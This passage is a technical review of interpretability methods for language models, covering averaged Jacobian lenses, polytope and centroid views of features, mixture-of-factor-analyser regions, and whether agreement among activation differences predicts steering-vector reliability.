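The averaged directions also worked for steering. When the model was internally representing an item from a category, such as soccer, the researchers swapped that item's lens vector for another's, such as rugby. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials. They also split a different kind of concept vector, based on average activations, into two parts, one made from a few lens vectors and the other the remainder. The lens part contained 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

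In an appendix, the researchers tried differentiating the second-to-last layer instead of the last, holding the attention weights fixed, and replacing the mean with the median. These versions of the lens gave fairly similar results. The researchers also varied the number of text sequences from 1 to 1,000, and the lens beat both alternatives with only 10 sequences.

The checks show that the average Jacobian is stable, but not that individual Jacobians agree or that ten of them are enough to estimate the average. Ten sequences contain about 83,000 pairs of positions, although pairs from the same sequence are not independent. With that many samples, one can estimate the mean accurately even if individual Jacobians are far from it.

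An independent replication on GPT-2 was much less favourable to the Jacobian lens. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and in the next size up it did so at 22 of 23 layers. This doesn't contradict the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who also found their lens worst at next-token prediction. But the replication also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to reconcile with a method that averages over future positions. The replication did not test whether the lens finds hidden intermediate concepts.

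The replication also showed that a few unusual Jacobians can change the average substantially. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did better. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens.

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication, using the same six kinds of prompt on three open models. They counted how often the hidden concept appeared among a lens's top ten words at any of the layers tested. The Jacobian lens did slightly better than the logit lens in Qwen-2.5 7B (40 per cent against 37) and LLaMA-3.2 3B (60 against 55), and slightly worse in OLMo-2 7B (48 against 50). Averaging Jacobians therefore gives little overall advantage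 over using no Jacobians in these smaller models, but the advantage was large for some tasks. On multi-step factual questions in Qwen, for example, the Jacobian lens succeeded on 57 per cent of prompts and the logit lens on 25 per cent.

### How individual Jacobians differ from their mean

Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took 96 texts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, contracts, poems and recipes. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians, eight per text, from the middle layer at one token to the last layer at the next token.

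They then compared the 100 largest singular values, which measure how strongly a Jacobian amplifies its most sensitive directions. In plots of these values, the mean Jacobian is separate from the individual ones. Plots of the leading singular subspaces, which compare directions instead of sizes, show a similar separation.

Averaging can produce this effect even when every Jacobian has the same singular values. Suppose one Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and another does the reverse. Each is most sensitive to one direction, but their mean multiplies both coordinates by 5.5, so it has no preferred direction. Ostrow and colleagues give a general version, in which the mean of many Jacobians with steeply falling singular values has singular values that are all equal.

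The plots show that the mean is not a typical Jacobian, but not how large the difference is. The spread may also look larger than it would on ordinary English text, because the sample includes Swahili, SQL and Japanese. The Jacobians cover only the next token, while the lens averages over many later positions, and this mismatch could make the individual contexts look more or less alike.

In a second experiment, Ostrow and colleagues fitted a lens to 512 Wikipedia articles and took the 50 input directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies most. They measured the response to a small step in each direction in 80 new contexts, drawn from news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, responses were more consistent across contexts along these directions than along random ones.

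This advantage is partly built in. For any direction v, the length of J̄v, where J̄ is the averaged Jacobian, equals

(average size of the response) × (agreement across later positions) × (agreement across contexts).

This product is largest for the lens's leading directions, so we should expect them to score well on agreement. But the agreement also extends to kinds of text other than the articles used to fit the lens. The scores fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, and fell fastest in Qwen3-14B, the largest model. Language-model Jacobians therefore agree much better in some directions than in others.

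### Exact Jacobians compared with the average

If differences between Jacobians were only noise, replacing the average with the exact Jacobian at each input should make a lens worse. Mackey and colleagues tested this in their three open models. They fitted the averaged lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, then replaced J in the formula with the exact Jacobian for the prompt being read.

The exact Jacobian came closer than the average to the model's own word probabilities. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they separate, fell from 10.4 to 6.8 in Qwen, from 7.3 to 4.1 in OLMo and from 4.7 to 3.3 in LLaMA. The remaining error is large, probably in part because both lenses leave out the constant term. However, the cosine between the lens's output and the model's was slightly higher for the average in all three models. In LLaMA, it was 0.61 for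 the average and 0.52 for the exact Jacobian.

Results for hidden concepts depended on the task. The table gives the median rank of the hidden concept, using the best rank across the layers tested. A rank of 1 means the lens ranked the concept first.

| Task | Qwen, average | Qwen, exact | OLMo, average | OLMo, exact | LLaMA, average | LLaMA, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 5 | 45 | 15 | 74 | 16 | 18 |
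| Arithmetic | 35 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Multilingual text | 6 | 53 | 9 | 89 | 3 | 23 |
| Correcting typos | 65.5 | 194.5 | 14.5 | 353 | 2 | 98.5 |
| Rhymes | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unstated themes | 2,658 | 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 | 2,247.5 | 114.5 | 980.5 |

The averaged Jacobian did better than the exact one on multi-step facts, multilingual text and typos in every model, which supports Gurnee and colleagues' argument for averaging. An exact Jacobian describes what a vector does in the current prompt, where the hidden concept is only a step towards the answer, while the average is more likely to decode the vector as the concept itself. Mackey and colleagues also suggest that contextual information adds noise to the exact Jacobian's readout.

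Arithmetic is the exception in all three models. In Qwen, the exact Jacobian typically ranked an intermediate result first, while the averaged Jacobian ranked it 35th. Averaging may discard something the model needs for calculation, such as how one number's effect depends on the others.

A less interesting explanation is that the exact Jacobian moves all small numbers to the top of the list, because it is better at predicting the next word, which in an arithmetic prompt is probably a number. The correct intermediate result would then often come first in at least one layer. Comparing the correct result's rank with the ranks of other numbers would distinguish the two explanations. The arithmetic test also has only 25 problems.

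### Cancellation along the directions that text produces

Mackey and colleagues also examined which parts of the Jacobians remain after averaging. Real text produces activations in only a small, curved subset of activation space. At any point, directions can be split into *tangent* directions, which run along this subset, and *normal* directions, which lead away from it. A Jacobian's tangent part describes how the output responds to changes that other text could cause.

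They estimated the tangent directions by finding tokens similar to those in the prompt and calculating how small changes towards those similar tokens would move the activations. An average of the normal parts alone did nearly as well as the full lens, putting the hidden concept in the top ten for 35 per cent of prompts in Qwen, 47 per cent in OLMo and 57 per cent in LLaMA. An average of the tangent parts alone did so for only 27, 19 and 37 per cent, although they had expected the tangent part to contain most of the lens's useful information.

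The tangent parts largely cancelled in the later layers of Qwen and LLaMA. Mackey and colleagues measured this with a coherence score,

‖mean Jacobian‖² / mean of ‖Jacobian‖²,

which is 1 if the Jacobians are identical and equals 1/(1 + S²), where S is the relative spread defined earlier. In Qwen, the tangent part's coherence was 88 per cent of the full Jacobian's at layer 12 but only 13 per cent at layer 24. In LLaMA, it fell from 66 per cent at layer 4 to 13 per cent at layer 24. OLMo's fell less, to 44 per cent at layer 28.

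The same cancellation can occur when all the Jacobians are identical, so it does not show that the model's response to realistic changes varies greatly between contexts. Suppose every Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the tangent directions at each input are a random 9 per cent of the dimensions. Because the tangent directions differ between inputs, keeping only the tangent part of each Jacobian gives different matrices, whose coherence is 0.09.

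At layer 24 of Qwen, the estimated tangent directions make up about 9 per cent of the dimensions, and the relative coherence is 0.13. In LLaMA, they make up about 8 per cent, and the relative coherence is also 0.13. Changes in the tangent directions could therefore explain most of the cancellation in these layers. OLMo's tangent directions make up only 3 per cent of the dimensions at layer 28, so its coherence of 0.44 is far above what random directions would give.

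The experiment shows that the full lens relies on how the model responds in directions along which its activations do not vary on ordinary text. Mackey and colleagues prove that this reliance makes it possible, in principle, to change a lens's readout without changing the model's output on ordinary text.

### Why an average of different slopes can still be useful

An averaged Jacobian can be the best linear summary of a function even when the individual Jacobians disagree. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain this with a result from statistics called Stein's identity. If the activations h follow a normal distribution, then

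E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear regression of the output f(h) on h, so averaging the local slopes gives the same map as fitting one linear approximation to all the data.

The function f(x) = x³ has a local slope of 3x², which is 0 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 2. Although the local slopes differ, their average is 3 when x has a standard normal distribution, which is exactly the slope of the best-fitting line from linear regression.

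The identity can fail badly for other distributions. For example, if x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the slope of x³ is 3 at both points, so the slopes agree perfectly and their average is 3. But the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1.

Averaging local slopes can also underestimate the regression slope. Let f equal x between −1 and 1 and stay constant outside that range, and suppose x is always 2 or −2. Both local slopes are 0, so their average misses the change in f between the two points. Since f is 1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = −2, the regression slope is 0.5. Something similar may contribute to the underestimate that Hernandez and colleagues correct with β, since the representations of different subjects could form clusters, with the output changing quickly between them.

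Ostrow and colleagues object to explaining the lens with this version of Stein's identity, because transformer activations are far from normally distributed. A few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that non-normal activations introduce an error. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this error and the one from nonlinearity were both larger in earlier layers. The regression argument is therefore most plausible in late layers, where the logit lens already works fairly well.

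### Whether the differences are noise

Hernandez and colleagues justify averaging by assuming that each context adds noise whose Jacobian averages to zero. Gurnee and colleagues instead assume that the context-specific part of the Jacobian reflects how the model is using a concept, and they remove it because they want to know which concepts are present.

Yan and colleagues provide some evidence for the noise interpretation. They measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total squared size. Building lenses from only the largest 20 per cent of Jacobians raised the average score for finding hidden concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, but using only the largest 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. They conclude that the Jacobians at the remaining positions act as noise.

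However, the filter selects Jacobians by size, regardless of how well they agree. The result suggests that small Jacobians can be left out, but the large ones could still differ from one another in meaningful ways. The score rose from 12.8 to 17.4 on arithmetic and from 40.1 to 48.4 on multilingual text, but fell slightly on multi-step facts. The experiment used one model and a lens fitted to 200 examples.

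Ostrow and colleagues used an artificial task in which they could control how much of the disagreement came from computation. They generated sequences from three hidden variables, each with two possible states. The tokens show either a variable's true state or its opposite, and a visible key in the previous token indicates which. To predict what comes next, a model has to reverse the visible state when the key indicates the opposite, so the same visible state should push the prediction in opposite directions under the two keys.

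If the two keys are equally common, the optimal predictor's Jacobians cancel exactly when averaged, so an averaged lens would show nothing for this variable even though each Jacobian is correct and necessary. If one key is more common, part of the effect survives. In small transformers trained on the task, the averaged Jacobians ranked the three variables in the predicted order, from most to least consistent, but the variable with equally common keys had much higher agreement across contexts than the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to convert context-dependent information into a context-independent form.

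Relation decoding is a more realistic example. A model's representation of Miles Davis contains both the instrument he played and the town where he was born. After "Miles Davis plays the", the model should continue with "trumpet", and after "Miles Davis was born in", it should continue with "Alton". The subject comes before the relation in both prompts, and a language model processes text from left to right, so the representation at the subject's last token is identical if the preceding text is the same.

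A single map can't turn one vector into two different answers, so either the Jacobians or the constants for the two relations must differ. Hernandez and colleagues found that adding a constant vector alone did poorly. At least part of what differs between contexts is the computation that selects the relevant fact. An average over all relations can show that "trumpet" and "Alton" are associated with the subject, but not which one the model will say.

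The same data could show how much of the remaining variation is noise. One would average Jacobians separately for each relation, language or task, then test each average on new prompts of the same kind and of other kinds. If an average predicts the model's output better on its own kind of prompt, the differences between the averages reflect differences in what the model computes. If all the averages predict equally well on every kind of prompt, the differences are probably noise.

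## Features described by region instead of by one direction

Averaging Jacobians separately for each relation or task requires knowing in advance how to divide the inputs. Researchers have proposed dividing inputs without relation or task labels, based on which units are active, a summary of the local Jacobian, or where activations cluster.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) begins by showing that the direction of a layer's activations is not enough to determine a network's prediction. In a purely linear network, doubling a layer's activations doubles every logit, so the predicted class stays the same. But scaling up an image classifier's activations for a photograph of a cougar, without changing their direction, changed the prediction to "cheetah".

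"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing a network by its *polytopes*, the activation regions that units in later layers create in a chosen layer's space. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one unit, so the network treats them almost alike unless that unit has unusually large weights. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

If features are better described by region than by one direction, a direction that responds to several unrelated things should pass through several regions that each have one meaning. Black and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the on/off patterns instead of the activations also gave meaningful groups. This is weak evidence that polytopes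 are the right regions for describing features, because any network that places similar inputs close together will produce such clusters. A harder test would project the activations onto one ambiguous direction and check whether the projected values form clusters with separate meanings.

Black and colleagues also found evidence that favours describing features by ordinary directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into additive parts, to find 64 directions in a layer of GPT-2 small. They found that these directions were largely single-meaning and concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

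They also predicted more borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured border density in InceptionV1 by counting the units whose state differed between two images and dividing by the distance between the two activation vectors. The density was higher between classes. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and did not appear in an untrained network. However, the count gives every border equal weight, and many borders barely change the gradient.

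The results supported the prediction about scaling less well. Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where borders are dense, but border density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin, while many class changes happened much farther out, where borders were sparse. The class can change without the activations crossing a border. For example, if scaling the activations by t gives two logits of 2t and t + 3, the logits swap order at t = 3 even though both slopes are constant.

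Defenders of the view that features are directions reply that it doesn't require the whole network to be linear. They read directions at a single layer, between nonlinear steps, and each nonlinear step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they are a good unit of meaning.

Transformers raise a further difficulty because they rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but could move the vector into a different polytope. Proponents of the polytope lens answer that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every border passes through the origin, rescaling never moves a vector across a border, so the vector's direction determines its region. This is true of the four-wedge function, but its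 gradient still differs from wedge to wedge. The answer is therefore consistent with the idea that a vector's direction carries its meaning, but it doesn't provide a single decoding direction that works in every region.

Individual polytopes also seem far too small to be units of meaning. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's activation, just after the first layer, in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in another. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output of the Qwen2 and OLMo models barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. The path seemed to cross a single border between two *stable regions*, but in the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gate units in the last layer alone changed sign along the way. The jumps became sharper with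 training and with model size. Gemma was an exception.

The Jacobian is small within a stable region and large at the border, much as it was large between the days on the weekday circle. Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions follow differences in meaning, but the prompt pairs with the gentlest changes consistently shared their last token, while the pairs with the sharpest changes did not. After only one layer, an activation probably represents its own token more than the meaning of the prompt, so these regions may mostly separate words.

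Black and colleagues are unsure whether the polytope lens's advantages outweigh its drawbacks. Directions can be added together, so researchers can study a few features and predict their combinations, but nobody has an equally simple way to combine regions.

### The linear centroids hypothesis

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the idea of features as directions but look for them in a different space. They summarise the Jacobian J at each input by a vector called the *centroid*,

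μ = Jᵀ1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying by ones adds up the rows of the Jacobian, so the centroid is the gradient of the sum of all the outputs, and one pass of backpropagation computes it. The hypothesis is that features are linear directions among centroids instead of among activations.

*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) proves that a layer of ReLUs divides its input space into a *power diagram*. Each region has a centroid μ and a number r called its radius, and a point x belongs to the region for which ‖x − μ‖² − r is smallest.

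The four-wedge function is the sum of the outputs of a layer with two units, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). When both units are on, the Jacobian's rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to the centroid (2, 1). The other three centroids are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the gradients of the other wedges. This layer has no constant terms, so r = ‖μ‖², and the rule reduces to picking the centroid with the largest dot product with x. At x = (1, 1), the dot products are 3, 1, 2 and 0, in the order the centroids are listed above, so x belongs to the region where both units are on. At (−0.5, 1), they are 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so only the second unit is on.

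A centroid is not the middle of its region, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) notes that it is likely to lie outside the region. For example, the centroid (1, 0) belongs to the wedge where only the first unit is on, but the point (1, 0) lies in the wedge where both units are on.

Walker and colleagues prove that if the centroids of successive regions lie on one line, the borders between those regions are parallel at that layer. The hypothesis concerns the differences between gradients, so it can hold even when the gradients point in different directions. For example, the centroids (2, 1) and (1, 1) lie on a horizontal line, but as gradients they are 18 degrees apart.

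### Evidence for centroids

Walker and colleagues tested whether centroids leave out information that a network does not use. They coloured each image in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with one of ten colours. In some versions of the dataset the colour matched the clothing label perfectly, and in others it was partly or completely random. For each of six levels of correlation between colour and label, they trained five convolutional networks to classify the clothing. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour, either from the activations entering the final two-layer classifier or from that classifier's centroids.

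The colour could be decoded from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, but from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. Walker and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if the network represents it without using it. More commonly, the word describes a correlation that the network does use, as when it recognises shirts by their colour. A centroid probe would detect that shortcut, which is useful, but would not filter it out.

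The test also gives the two probes different information. If the classifier's two layers have ReLUs between them, its centroid is a fixed linear function of which hidden units are on. A probe trained on those on/off states would be a fairer comparison than one trained on activations from before the classifier, and would show whether the centroid adds anything beyond those states.

Walker and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on centroids from the image encoder DINOv2. Linear classifiers were more accurate on new images when they used these centroid features than when they used features learned from activations, and more of the centroid features were active on those images. The centroid features were also closer to features learned from a later model, DINOv3, while many activation features had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the closest DINOv3 feature. This comparison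 between models is hard to interpret because reordering one model's activation coordinates, with matching changes to its weights, would change the cosines without changing what the model computes.

The circuit experiment used a neuron in GPT-2 Large that Joseph Miller and Clement Neo had identified as responsible for predicting the word "an". The prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". For each neuron in the 31st layer's multi-layer perceptron, or MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), Walker and colleagues measured how much manipulating the neuron changed the centroid, relative to the centroid's length. They averaged this over 256 points near the original activation. The known neuron scored around the 99.8th percentile. About ten of the layer's 5,120 neurons would rank above it, so the method produces a short list that still needs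 checking. The experiment also used only one prompt and one neuron whose role was known in advance.

### Does a feature have to separate the activations?

Walker and colleagues motivate their hypothesis with a lemma about when a ReLU network can represent two groups of inputs as distinct features. According to the lemma, the groups' activations must be linearly separable at some layer, but separability is not enough. The second claim is right, since later layers can leave the difference unused or erase it.

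The proof of the first half has a gap. It assumes that the network must give the two groups different activation patterns. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − 2

for x between −1 and 1. The unit is always on and f(x) = x, so the output distinguishes negative from positive inputs although they share one activation pattern. The conclusion can fail too. If one group consists of −1 and 1 and the other consists of 0, the outputs of the two groups never coincide, but no threshold separates them at any layer.

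The first half holds under a stricter definition, where two features count as distinct only if a threshold on some output separates them. The last hidden layer must then separate them too, because the output is an affine function of that layer.

The example also exposes a problem for the hypothesis. The centroid of f is 1 at every input, so it does not indicate whether x is negative or positive, although that is exactly what f reads. A centroid describes how a network responds to changes in its input, so it reflects a concept only if the concept alters that response. If the network reads a concept along the same direction everywhere, which is the ideal case for the linear representation hypothesis, the centroids can fail to reflect that concept.

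### What adding up the outputs loses

A network with outputs x₁ and −x₁ has a centroid of zero, even though both outputs depend on x₁. This kind of cancellation is systematic in classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked a version of this numerically on random logit matrices and found that no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

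Subtracting the mean logit from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the logits add up to zero at every input, so every centroid becomes zero. The centroid of a whole classifier is the gradient of the part of the logits that softmax removes.

A similar problem affects the GPT-2 experiment. The centroid of an MLP is the gradient of the sum of the MLP's outputs, but GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream's coordinates each time a layer reads from it, so that sum does not affect later layers.

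Centroids may still work in practice because they depend on which units are on, in which case they would act as labels for regions rather than as directions the network uses. One could test this by replacing the vector of ones with random vectors. If the probes and dictionaries worked equally well, the sum of the outputs would have no special role. Walker and colleagues also leave out the radii, which hold the constant terms, and ResNet-50's predictions depended heavily on those terms.

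### Gaussian regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, define regions by where activations occur, without using the network's borders or gradients. Their *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA) describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the region's average activation, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which activations in that region tend to vary, and z gives the position along them. Here μₖ really is a centre, unlike the centroids of a power diagram. The model assigns each activation a probability of belonging to each region, and training adjusts the centres, directions and noise to make the observed activations as likely as possible.

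Models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region were fitted to 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words such as "Institute" and "Museum", while the region's local directions separate sports leagues from political bodies. Broader concepts spread over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

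Shafran and colleagues tested localisation with a benchmark that measures whether a method can isolate one variable in a model and change the output by altering only that variable. The variables are a place's continent, language or country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions in which activations vary most, and DAS is a supervised method that learns where the variable is. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

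| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
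| Llama 3.1 | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the sparse autoencoders on every variable, but the comparison favours it. For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted small MFAs to the benchmark's own training examples, while the autoencoders were general-purpose.

The results also don't establish that regions are necessary. For the three facts about places, a single factor analyser covering the whole space did as well as the mixture. For answer position, it reached only about 35 per cent in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence for locality. But the single analyser may have had too few directions, since it had only as many as one region of the mixture. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it came close to the mixture in Gemma and beat it in Llama.

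In steering tests, a language model judged how well the steered text expressed a concept and how fluent it was. The MFA's median score was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with a weaker result at one of Llama's two layers. Its text was slightly less fluent on average. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

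The two methods also steer differently. With a sparse autoencoder, Shafran and colleagues added a multiple of a fixed direction. With an MFA, they moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

(1 − α)x + αμₖ.

Steering adds α(μₖ − x) to the activation x, so the direction of the change depends on x. Because every x moves toward the same centre, μₖ, this can work even if gradients point in different directions at different inputs, provided the model expresses the concept at the centre. Adding μₖ as an ordinary steering vector instead lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.12.

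An MFA describes an activation with fewer parts than a sparse autoencoder does, which can reduce accuracy. Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders always reconstructed activations more accurately, but in their figures the largest MFA had the lower error at two of the four layers. More seriously, an MFA must assign even an unfamiliar activation to one of its existing regions, however poorly it fits.

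### What the proposals imply for gradients

In a ReLU network, the gradient of a readout is constant inside each polytope. The polytope lens predicts that this gradient changes little within a group of polytopes that share a meaning and more between groups, even when the activations are equally far apart. If gradients agree just as well between groups as within them, one global direction is enough for that readout.

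Under the linear centroids hypothesis, the gradient of the summed outputs should vary along a line that corresponds to a feature. This implies little about the gradient of any particular logit. An experiment would favour centroids over global directions only if changing a feature found among centroids altered the output more predictably than changing one found among activations. The advantage should also disappear when the sum gives each output a random weight instead of a weight of one.

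An MFA models only the activations, so it doesn't predict gradients. Two of its regions could have identical gradients and differ only in their constant terms, like the two clusters on either side of a strip in the earlier example. Global directions would then be enough to read changes in a concept, and the regions would be needed only for the starting points.

Disagreement between regions would not be enough to reject global directions. For example, the gradient of a product of two linear features falls into distinct groups, but they all lie in the plane spanned by the two features' directions. A fair test would compare one direction per region with a global subspace of a few dimensions, and with directions fitted to random groups of inputs that match the regions in size. The regional description would be the best of the three if it most accurately predicted how the readout responds to small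 changes at new inputs.

The closest existing evidence comes from Sattelberg and colleagues. In Inception-v3, they found that ten averaged maps per output worked far better than one, but they needed the full network's gradient to choose among the ten. An MFA assigns a region from the activation alone, so if the Jacobians were averaged within each MFA region, choosing a map would not require the gradient.

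## Whether consistency predicts when linear tools work

A consistency score is useful in practice if it predicts whether a steering vector, a relation decoder or a gradient-based method will work before anyone tries it. Most of the evidence concerns related scores, such as agreement among activation differences or the distance over which a linear prediction holds. Researchers have hardly tested whether agreement between gradients predicts success.

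### What a valid test needs

1. *A score fixed in advance.* A researcher who adjusts the score's layer or prompt after seeing how the tool performed is fitting the results rather than predicting them.
2. *An independent measure of success.* *Curveball Steering* (2026), for instance, partly judges its steering with linear classifiers trained on activations. A method could move activations across a classifier's boundary without changing the text very much.
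3. *Held-out cases of the right kind.* If the score ranks behaviours by how easy they are to steer, the test needs new behaviours. New prompts for the old behaviours are not enough.
4. *Simpler predictors to beat.* These include the length of the steering vector, the depth of the layer and how often the relevant words appear in the training data.

### Agreement among activation differences

Adding a vector v with strength λ to the activations at an input x changes a readout by approximately

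λ g(x)·v,

where g(x) is the readout's gradient. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) derives a version of this formula for a network that models particle collisions. It follows that a vector of fixed length has the largest effect when it lines up with the gradients. If g(x)·v is negative, a small step pushes that input the wrong way.

The main test of a geometric predictor used a different quantity. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat each question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour filled in and once with the other answer. They subtracted the second activation vector from the first to get an activation difference, then averaged 250 of these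 differences to get the steering vector.

They then steered the model on 500 new questions per behaviour and measured the change in the difference between the logit of the matching answer and the logit of the other. Steering moved this difference the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on between 3 and 50 per cent of questions for individual behaviours. Behaviours with a higher average cosine between the activation differences and the steering vector had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering went the wrong way.

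Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the analysis and reports that the rank correlations with both outcomes are statistically significant. It uses the same model and 36 behaviours, so it is not an independent replication.

The thesis also allows a rough estimate of how strongly the differences agree. For each behaviour, Braun divided the lengths of the individual differences by the length of their average. The mean ratio was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. Its inverse is the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector, weighted by length, so the cosine was about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. Even for the easiest behaviours, the differences were typically about 60 degrees from the steering vector. For 500 random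 directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine with their mean would be about 0.04.

This is a fairly good test by the four requirements. The score comes only from the training questions, and success is measured by the model's answers to other questions. But nobody chose a cut-off using some behaviours and tested it on new ones, and part of the result has a simpler explanation. When differences agree, they cancel less in the average, so the steering vector is longer. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with high agreement were also steered more strongly. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because a longer vector does not change the sign of a small effect.

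Both works also tested a second predictor, which is how well the steering direction separates the activations for matching answers from those for non-matching ones. They measured this with the discriminability index

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical spread within each group),

after projecting the activations onto the steering direction. A higher d′ also went with larger and more reliable effects. The two predictors correlate with each other, so they do not amount to two separate confirmations.

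The thesis repeated the separation test with directions from trained linear classifiers. These directions separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a probe can decode concepts the model does not use, because the thesis measured separation on the same activations it used to train the classifiers. There were only 1,000 of these activations in 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling perfectly.

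### Why this is not gradient agreement

Activation differences are encoding directions, while the success of steering depends on the readout's gradients. The two are related because if the readout is higher at one activation than at another, its average slope along the line from the lower to the higher must be positive. When all the differences point the same way, the steering vector points along all of these lines.

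However, a positive average slope does not guarantee a positive slope at the point where steering starts. Also, Braun recorded the differences after the prompt already contained the answer letter, but steering is meant to change which letter the model chooses. The logits that determine that choice come from an earlier position, so they may not be higher at the "matching" end of the line.

In one case in the thesis, agreement rose but steering did not become more reliable. Braun also built steering vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show the behaviour or avoid it, with no answer filled in. With these prompts, for most behaviours, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. If the differences have equal lengths, this requires a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the easiest behaviours under the original prompts.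 Yet no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and under every type, steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of questions the wrong way.

This is probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences shared whatever those instructions added to the activations, even if it was unrelated to the behaviour. The test questions had the same format as the original prompts, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage. Still, agreement seems to predict which behaviours are easier to steer when the prompt format is fixed, but not which format gives the better vector.

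### Other predictors of steering

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that the size of the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits and impressions of famous scientists. The Pearson correlation between separation and success was −0.05 and the rank correlation was −0.12. Neither was significant. With 50 behaviours, a true correlation above about 0.25 is unlikely.

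This does not contradict Braun's result. Bas and Novak describe separation sometimes as the difference in activations and sometimes as the difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Neither version measures whether the differences point in the same direction. Unlike d′, neither divides by the spread within each group, and when that spread is large, two groups with distant means can still overlap heavily.

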